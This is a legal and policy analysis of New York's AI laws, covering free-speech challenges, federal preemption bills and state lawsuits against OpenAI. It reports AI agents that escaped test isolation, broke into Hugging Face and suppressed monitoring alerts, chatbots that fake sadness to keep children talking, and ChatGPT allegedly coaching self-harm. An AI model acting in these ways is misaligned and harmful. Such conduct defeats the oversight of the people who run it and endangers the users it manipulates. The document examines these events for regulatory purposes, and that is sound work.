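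In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the main court decision on age checks, the Supreme Court in June 2025 upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The majority reasoned that a state may keep children from seeing sexual material that is obscene for minors, and that requiring proof of age is an ordinary way to do it. It treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied a fairly lenient test.

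This decision helps New York defend an age check for sexually explicit conversations. It is much less useful for the rest of the list, because no similar rule lets a state keep opinions or compliments from teenagers. New York can point out that its law is less restrictive than the Texas one, which bars unverified adults from the whole site. But a judge would still ask why adults should have to prove their age before a chatbot can give them an opinion, such as which of two poems it prefers.

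Results in cases about social media are mixed. FIRE lists California, Utah, Arkansas, Florida and Texas as states where similar restrictions were enjoined, repealed or vetoed. But in September 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its law on addictive feeds for minors, which resembles New York's SAFE for Kids Act. The court did not rule on the age checks because that part had not yet taken effect.

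### Banned features and lawful speech

The chatbot law bans some things that almost nobody would defend, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide. It also bars chatbots from giving personal opinions, even when a user asks for one, so a chatbot cannot legally tell a 17-year-old whether it thinks the ending of her short story works.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. She also said that states are moving from requiring disclosures and crisis protocols to regulating how chatbots are designed. Vague wording is a bigger problem for design rules, because a company can copy a required warning word for word but has to guess what counts as flattery and then retrain a model to avoid it.

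The trade groups gave many examples, some of which do not apply to the final law. The Business Council objected to a ban on words such as "I" and "me," but lawmakers dropped the ban. CCIA was concerned about customer service bots, but the law exempts bots that can discuss only customer service.

Other examples remain convincing. CCIA notes that a ban on encouraging users to "self-isolate" could cover basic public health advice, such as telling a teenager with measles to stay home. The Business Council cites a tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer," which still looks like a personal opinion and perhaps flattery. It also objects that a company gets no chance to correct an innocent mistake before facing a penalty, and that telling users they are talking to an AI is no defense.

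CCIA would limit the law to children under 13, the age used in the main federal law on children's online privacy. That would avoid most of the difficulty with older teenagers' rights but leave out Adam Raine, who was 16, and most of the other teenagers whose deaths led lawmakers to act.

The best reply to the speech objection treats these features as product design. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, to keep them talking out of guilt. A chatbot that tells a child it will be lonely without her is making a probably false claim about a commercial product, and states have long been able to punish businesses for deceiving customers. This argument works well for invented feelings and fake friendships, but it does little to justify the ban on opinions, since a chatbot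 that says it prefers one ending to another deceives no one if the student knows she is talking to software.

A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. FIRE argues that it is, because the developer makes expressive choices in designing the chatbot and the user chooses the words of the prompt. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered the question in a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. The judge wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

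If chatbot output is speech, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is a difficult precedent for New York. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that a state cannot invent a new category of speech that is off limits to children, and it found California's evidence of harm too weak because the studies showed correlation at best. New York's evidence about flattery and memory is no stronger, since it consists largely of surveys of chatbot use and a few terrible cases.

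The ban on personal opinions is therefore probably the law's weakest provision, and the bans on sexual content and on encouraging self-harm are among its safest. If courts strike down one ban, the others could survive, because the New York State Senate's text includes a severability clause, which tells courts to leave the rest of the law in force.

### Forcing companies to publish

The RAISE Act raises a different speech question because it makes companies say things they might prefer not to. In its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025), the technology trade association NetChoice listed compelled speech among its reasons for opposing the act. The request addressed the June 2025 version, but the present act also requires companies to write and publish safety documents. FIRE (2026) objects more generally that mandatory labels and disclaimers on AI-generated expression can make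 people "government mouthpieces for views they may not hold."

FIRE's objection is weak when applied to the reminder that a companion chatbot is not human, because the reminder states a fact rather than a view. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has generally let states require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. A federal judge in Manhattan applied that rule in October 2025 when he dismissed a retail trade group's challenge to New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act. He saw nothing controversial in a true statement about how a store had set a price.

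A frontier AI framework is harder to defend on this ground because it can run to dozens of pages and the company has to explain how it judges dangers that experts disagree about. Courts have blocked some laws that required companies to write about contested subjects. In 2023, a federal judge in New York blocked a state law that made social networks publish a policy on hateful conduct, and the state appealed. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and disinformation. The same court also blocked a California rule requiring companies to assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content.

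New York could argue that those laws pushed companies to take positions on what other people may say, while the RAISE Act requires companies to explain how they keep their own products from causing a disaster. Chemical plants that must file emergency plans do not usually object that this is compelled speech. The comparison is good but imperfect, because some of the danger from an AI model lies in the information it gives people. The state still seems more likely to win than to lose. The largest developers also already publish most of this material voluntarily, so they would gain little by suing.

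The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could face a stronger free-speech objection. NetChoice had no reason to raise it, because it was writing about a much narrower ban. Suppose the head of a laboratory writes in a newspaper that fears of AI-made bioweapons are "science fiction." If the company's own tests had shown that its model could help a novice make one, the state could call the statement misleading. The executive would call it an opinion in a public debate, which the First Amendment strongly protects. A careful ASSET Unit would limit its cases to factual claims, such as whether a company had run a particular test.

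### Incident reports the public cannot request

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption has no time limit and applies regardless of what a report contains.

This is a lot of secrecy for a law whose stated purpose is transparency. People who live near a laboratory, or whose hospital uses its models, have no right to see reports of incidents there. If OpenAI had reported the July 2026 break-in to a state office without announcing it, the public might have known only that unidentified attackers had entered Hugging Face's systems.

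The public records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets, records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety, and records whose release would compromise the computer security of a company that shared them. The blanket exemption therefore matters most for other information, which could include facts that are merely embarrassing.

The security argument for the exemption is persuasive for many reports, since a description of how a model escaped its monitoring could help someone arrange another escape. Relying on a records officer to recognize which technical details are dangerous would also be risky.

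The other argument is that companies will be more candid if the public will not read their reports. This has some force because the required report is so short. A company that expected to see its report in a newspaper would have its lawyers remove everything beyond the minimum, and in a doubtful case it might not report at all. But the exemption does not stop DIGIT from passing the report to the Attorney General, who can sue and is probably the reader the company fears most.

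Aviation offers a compromise, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers, removes identifying details and publishes the reports. Hiding a reporter's identity is harder with so few AI companies reporting. Publishing reports after a delay of perhaps two years might work better, since by then the company should have fixed the weakness or retired the model.

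The secrecy also has limits. The exemption removes the public's right to demand a report, but it does not clearly forbid DIGIT from releasing one. The act requires DIGIT to restrict access to internal-use summaries but has no matching requirement for incident reports. A journalist could also ask for DIGIT's own records of how many reports it received or when it sent any to James's office, because the exemption covers the reports themselves. If the ASSET Unit sued over an incident, its complaint would normally be public. Otherwise, the public will have to rely on DIGIT's annual reports, the first of which is not due until 2028.

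### New bans by regulation

The Business Council of New York State says the Attorney General's power to ban more chatbot features creates "unbounded regulatory risk" with no legislative guardrails. The law does give one office a good deal of power, since the Attorney General's staff also helped write it and will enforce it.

"Unbounded" is an exaggeration, though, because a new ban has to concern simulated companionship or the deception of minors. James could not use this power to stop chatbots from writing students' essays. Normally, she must also follow the State Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, accept comments for at least 60 days and respond to them. Companies can then ask a court to annul the rule.

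New York's courts sometimes annul rules. In 2014, the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the Board of Health had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. James would be in a stronger position than the board was, because the legislature has expressly told her to identify more features.

Her office's rules under the SAFE for Kids Act suggest how long rulemaking might take. Hochul signed that act in June 2024. The office proposed its rules in September 2025, took comments until December and published the final version in July 2026, to take effect six months later, so companies had plenty of warning. An emergency rule would be much faster because it can take effect at once. It can last for 90 days and be extended. The office would have to explain why public health, safety or welfare could not wait, and a company could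 challenge that explanation in court.

The power to write rules could also help companies. James could use it to define flattery, or to confirm that a chatbot may tell a sick child to stay home. Much of the uncertainty that Gluck and the trade groups complain about would disappear if James's office published a few pages of examples before the law took effect.

Future attorneys general will have the same power and may have different ideas about what is bad for children. One might try to ban features that let a chatbot act as a confidant to teenagers with questions about religion or sexuality. Such a feature could well count as simulating an interpersonal relationship, so the wording of the law might not prevent the ban. Opponents would probably have to rely on the First Amendment.

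## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could end much of the ASSET Unit's work on frontier models by passing a law that overrides the RAISE Act. Since December 2025, President Trump has been trying to get a similar result without Congress, which is much harder. The unit's work on scams, data security and children's chatbots is less at risk, because the main federal proposals would not affect most of it.

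### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute what states may not regulate. Without such a clause, a court can still find preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if Congress regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left states no room. Federal agencies can also preempt state law by regulation, but only with power that Congress gave them.

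An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can use one to direct the Justice Department to sue New York, but not to cancel a New York statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules and carry out an international court's judgment. Trump implicitly accepted this limit in his order by directing his advisers to draft preemption legislation for Congress.

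### The order of December 11, 2025

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the U.S. Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

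The order also pressures states without going to court. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states that would not agree to stop enforcing such laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

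The order has exceptions for child safety, for computing and data center infrastructure, and for state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions limit only the legislation that Trump's advisers may recommend. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law such as New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features.

The Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. The communications commission's deadline runs from the list's publication, so the delay also held up the part of the order aimed most directly at laws like the RAISE Act. MultiState reports that the threat to broadband money still influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026. New York's legislature still passed its second chatbot law that June.

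### Colorado and the courts

The order criticizes only one state law by name, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to stop automated systems from discriminating against protected groups. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

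The administration therefore got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a precedent it could use against New York. How much the lawsuits contributed is hard to know, because Polis had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024 and legislators had already postponed it once.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The theory is that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful output forces its developer to deceive customers, which the FTC's own statute forbids. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC has the stronger argument, because a policy statement only explains how an agency reads its statute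 and does not bind courts. The theory would barely affect the RAISE Act anyway, because the act does not require a model to change its output.

Neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling by the end of November 2026, and press coverage through early December did not mention a lawsuit over the RAISE Act. A lawsuit could still come at any time, since a company can sometimes challenge a law before the state enforces it.

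The task force would have a difficult case against the RAISE Act. Few federal rules cover frontier models, so the government would probably rely on the First Amendment or interstate commerce rather than on a conflict with federal law. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected an interstate commerce challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pigs were raised in other states. New York's act is easier to defend because it treats local and outside companies alike and applies only to models with some link to the state.

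### The argument for one national rule

In November 2025, Trump said that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). In his order, he argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. In March 2026, the White House added a legislative framework, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

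AI companies have made similar arguments. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then pending in state legislatures. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law, so the industry's position is now less uniform.

The best part of the argument for overriding state AI laws concerns democracy more than cost. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a company that changes its safety practices to satisfy New York will usually change them for customers in Ohio too, even though Ohioans cannot vote in New York elections. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy."

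States reply that Congress has not given them a national rule to defer to. Governor Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions." In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers looked for another way to pass a ban that autumn, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Before the order was issued, James joined 35 other attorneys general from both parties in urging congressional leaders to reject such a ban.

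Four days after the order, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." This legal argument concerns who may preempt state laws and leaves open whether a national rule would be wise. It is correct, but it would not help New York against an act of Congress.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for frontier models. New York, California and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, and New York's heaviest duties do not apply to start-ups. The remaining differences, such as reporting deadlines and Illinois's audits, are a modest burden for large frontier developers. The complaint is more persuasive for chatbots, where a company might have to build a version without memory for unverified users in one state and follow different design rules in another. Yet the leading bills in Congress would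 preempt the frontier laws and leave the chatbot laws in place.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) on June 4, 2026. The draft would bar states for three years after enactment from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a company does before it makes a model available, including deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still enforce laws of general application and laws on what happens at or after deployment.

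Trahan's office said the frontier laws in New York, California and Illinois would be "federalized," and state attorneys general would enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

The line between development and deployment would be hard to apply to the RAISE Act. A promise to test a model before release concerns development, so New York could not enforce it. An incident involving a model already on sale happens after deployment, so James could argue that New York may still require a report. The two sides could also disagree about unreleased models, because the draft counts a model as deployed once a developer makes it "available for use," without specifying that the user must be outside the company.

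The draft also had benefits for the states. It would have protected AI workers nationwide from retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law, and workers who won their cases would have received double back pay. The protection would have covered an engineer in San Francisco who reported such a violation to James's office.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but considered it net-negative because of its sweeping preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake," and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

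### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its preemption clause has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

The meaning of "new" could be disputed. James could argue that a state law already in force when Congress acts is not new, but a company would probably win against that argument. It would answer that the clause also bars states from enforcing such obligations, which would make little sense if the clause applied only to future laws. It could also cite the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names the RAISE Act as one of the clause's targets.

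New York would lose most of its own law but could help enforce a federal one that is tougher in several ways.

- **Incidents.** Theft of model weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. If the models in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were above the computing threshold, OpenAI would very probably have had to report it.
- **Audits.** Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organization to assess their safety practices at least every six months, with access to unredacted records.
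- **Penalties.** The maximum is $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A company that published its framework thirty days late could owe $30 million, compared with probably $1 million in New York.

Under the bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring their own lawsuits. James would normally have to notify the U.S. Attorney General before suing. If the Justice Department sued the same company over the same violations, her case would have to wait until the federal one ended. An administration that disliked her lawsuit could therefore delay it by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

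The bill would give a large developer a year after enactment to publish a framework that meets the federal rules, but the preemption clause has no matching delay. For up to a year, New York might be unable to enforce its own rule while the federal one did not yet apply.

The computing threshold may matter more in the long run. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold as New York, 10^26 operations, and federal officials could only raise it. Some of Anthropic's best models in 2026 already appear to fall below it. New York can lower its own threshold now, but it would probably lose that option under the bill, and Congress would have to pass another law to lower the federal one.

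### The bills that would keep stronger state laws

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption." The federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more than it does, according to Broadband Breakfast.

That is a large concession to the states, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. New York's act defines large companies more broadly. It would require a framework from a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $300 million on AI over three years, but the July bill would not make that company publish one. The bill is stricter on audits and incidents. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, the entire RAISE Act could be preempted, whereas a duty-by-duty comparison would let New York keep its stronger provisions. Trahan could prevent years of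 litigation by specifying a duty-by-duty comparison in the bill.

Three other representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the federal government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Sponsor Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said it leaves states room to set their own safeguards. The sponsors are still working on the bill's text, and its wording will determine how much room states have.

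Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that it could prevent stronger rules later.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The new members' terms begin on January 3, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. Bills that have not become law by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, so a law like the original July version is less likely and Trahan's revision has a better chance.

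Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Preemption therefore needs Democratic votes, and Democrats probably cannot pass a federal floor without his signature. Jung argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise, and the election has strengthened that argument.

Most likely, no federal law will pass in early 2027 and the ASSET Unit will begin enforcing the RAISE Act as written. A serious AI accident could change that quickly. The new majorities cannot disband the litigation task force by themselves, but they can question its officials at hearings and try to cut its funding.

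### How exposed the unit's powers are

The table shows what would probably happen to the main laws that the ASSET Unit enforces. The last column assumes that the final bills match their sponsors' descriptions.

| Law or duty | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI frameworks | Mostly lost for three years | Lost | Kept where stricter than federal law |
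| Transparency reports | Arguable, since they are due at release | Lost | Kept where stricter |
| Internal-use summaries | Arguable | Lost | Kept where stricter |
| Critical safety incident reports | Kept for released models, arguable for others | Lost | Kept where stricter |
| RAISE Act ban on misleading safety statements | Arguable | Probably lost | Probably kept |
| Chatbot law for minors | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |
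| Companion chatbot law for all ages | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |
| Deceptive practices, data security, advertising and intimate-image laws | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |

The table has no column for the executive order because the order does not displace any of these laws. The unit itself would remain under every proposal, since James can organize her staff as she likes.

Section 63(12) of the Executive Law would also survive as a law of general application, but James could not use it to enforce the RAISE Act, because a claim of repeated illegality requires that the company broke a valid law. She could try to base the claim on violations of the new federal act, as her office already says it can do with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The company would object that she was trying to avoid the specific route Congress had given state attorneys general, which includes notice to the federal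 government. A fraud claim would be safer, because it would not depend on either AI law.

The White House's framework threatens the unit's consumer cases more than either version of the Obernolte and Trahan bill does. It recommends that states not penalize AI developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress adopted that rule, James could still sue a scammer who cloned an investor's voice, but she would have trouble suing the company that sold the cloning tool without checking for consent, which may be the only defendant able to pay.

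Preemption could also affect lawsuits that the unit has already filed. The Obernolte and Trahan preemption clauses would both bar states from enforcing the laws they displace, and neither makes an exception for pending cases. A company that James sued under the RAISE Act in 2027 would therefore have a good reason to delay the case if a federal bill looked close to passing.

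## What other state attorneys general are doing

By November 17, 2026, the day James announced the ASSET Unit, eleven other states had sued OpenAI. Ten of the suits are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, and the eleventh, California's, is about how the company tests its most advanced models. The states rely mostly on consumer protection and nuisance laws that long predate chatbots. More suits of this kind are very likely in 2027. Suits under the new frontier AI laws are less likely, because few states have such a law and few attorneys general have the staff to enforce one.

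### Frontier laws in three states

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect a year before the RAISE Act will. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
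| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Usual deadline for those reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| First annual report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

Illinois has the third law, SB 315, which requires outside audits of large developers. If an auditor found that a company had skipped a promised test, Illinois would have a much better start on a case than New York usually will.

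By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, the press had not reported a lawsuit under it. This suggests that a rush of RAISE Act cases in January is unlikely. California's emergency officials said that the year's best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, did not have to be reported. The state's first annual reports, on incidents and on what AI workers have told the state, are due starting in January 2027. They should give some idea of whether there are violations of SB 53 to pursue.

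More states may require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this requirement that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Texas instead has a general AI law, in force since January 2026, that bans building or deploying a system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce it, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. Few companies have that intent, and the law is hard to use against one that is only careless.

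### Who has the staff

A few other attorneys general have assigned people to AI. In 2024, Texas set up a team to enforce its privacy laws, including against AI companies. In January 2025, New Jersey began a program on discrimination by automated systems, run by the attorney general's civil rights division. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in early 2026 that his office was building an AI oversight program. Texas and New Jersey have no frontier AI law to enforce.

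At least 46 states have named someone to direct their AI initiatives, according to StateScoop's report on the ASSET Unit. These officials manage how the state government itself uses AI, for example whether a benefits agency may answer questions with a chatbot. They cannot sue OpenAI, and the number of them doesn't indicate how much enforcement is coming.

North Carolina Attorney General Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, and Utah Attorney General Derek Brown, a Republican, lead a multistate AI task force. They started it in November 2025 with OpenAI, Microsoft and the Attorney General Alliance. The task force aims to spot new problems early, agree on basic safeguards that developers should adopt, and give states a standing forum to discuss AI.

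The task force can't issue subpoenas or fines, and companies aren't legally required to follow its safeguards. It could still help with enforcement indirectly. If OpenAI agreed there that a safeguard was basic and then left it out of a product, a state could quote the agreement in court. That may make companies reluctant to agree to much, especially now that so many state attorneys general, the group's natural audience, are suing one of its founding partners. Neither North Carolina nor Utah is among the eleven states.

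A small office can also hire outside lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of the states share the same counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages. So a state does not need its own AI unit to sue an AI company, at least over a widely used product whose failures are already public. It would be harder to reuse another state's complaint in a dispute about whether a laboratory followed its own safety framework.

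### California's case over the testing of AI agents

On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), his central allegation is that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Bonta also says OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive.

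His most damaging evidence may concern how many incidents OpenAI disclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI might answer that many of the others were trivial, or that it never presented the 27 as a complete list. The gap is misleading only if the company's public statements led people to think there were no other incidents.

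Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later. The state had unusual help in moving this quickly, because OpenAI and outside researchers had already published long accounts of the break-in. Investigating an incident that a company had kept quiet would take far longer.

The consumer claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so the state can use the statute to enforce other laws. A practice can also be unfair even if no other law forbids it, which helps Bonta because SB 53 does not require a company to test its models safely. To prove fraud, the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived.

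Neither Xinhua nor Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions SB 53 in describing the claims. If SB 53 plays no part, the country's most important frontier AI case so far does not depend on a frontier AI law.

**The nuisance claim** is bolder. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares, and the traditional examples are a blocked road or a polluted river. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, says that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments."

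Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted for use in homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Bonta has the advantage of suing in California, but lead paint was in many houses, while the known damage from the break-in was small. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua.

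The state will therefore have to rely on the risk of future harm. Boone reports that Bonta considers critical infrastructure and public institutions to be at risk. The state has some precedent, since courts have long treated explosives stored carelessly near a town as a nuisance even before any explosion. OpenAI can reply that the danger has passed because it has since isolated its tests better and added monitoring. Bonta answers that, as of October, the company was still finding agents that could suppress monitoring alerts.

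The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would come to $400,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents, but $5 billion if the judge counted a million Californians who had read a misleading safety claim. A California appeals court accepted a high count in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

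OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. His objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. But it is a weak defense against a charge of deception, because a competitor's having the same technical problem would not excuse OpenAI if it misdescribed its safety practices.

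James could bring a similar fraud claim under section 63(12), if New York's highest court leaves that law broad enough. For misleading statements made after January 1, she will also be able to use the RAISE Act. Its maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation is 400 times what California is seeking from each defendant, but she would have no obvious way under the Act to count each reader as a separate violation.

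### The suits over ChatGPT's users

The table lists every state that had sued OpenAI by November 17.

| State | Filed | Party of the attorney general | Main subject | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 2026 | Republican | Safety claims and harm to users, especially children | Pending in October |
| Arizona | October 14 | Democratic | The same, plus public nuisance | Pending in mid-November |
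| Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October 14 | Republican | The same, plus public nuisance | Pending in mid-November |
| California | November 16 | Democratic | Testing of advanced models | Newly filed |
| Oregon | November 17 | Democratic | Claims that ChatGPT is safe for children | Newly filed |

Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Florida later became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its suit also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, mentions a separate criminal investigation. Prosecutors opened it after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people.

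The eight October suits accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was giving dangerous medical advice, feeding delusions and coaching some users to hurt themselves or others. The states also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that every allegation may predate August 2026, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Even then, a company can owe penalties for past conduct after fixing its product. The fix would matter more to a judge deciding whether to order further changes.

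Oregon alleges that the teen version's safeguards are easy to get around and that it failed to alert parents when a child asked about suicide or eating disorders, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). An investigator can check both claims with a test account. OPB also reports that no specific incident in Oregon prompted the suit.

Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion from OpenAI, which would equal 81,400 willful violations at the state consumer law's maximum of $25,000 each. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) presents the case as part of a wider campaign to protect children. Six days later, Oregon joined Virginia in suing Elon Musk's companies over sexual images generated by Grok.

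OpenAI replies that no system can be perfect and that it has age protections many competitors lack. The company also says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teen users go there for things like learning and information (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But the average is a poor measure of use by the few who talk to it for hours at night, who are the ones the states are worried about.

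Some of the October suits also concern frontier AI. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned. That goes far beyond anything James could get under the RAISE Act. A judge is unlikely to grant it because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned, and an order about future research has little to do with a misleading claim to parents.

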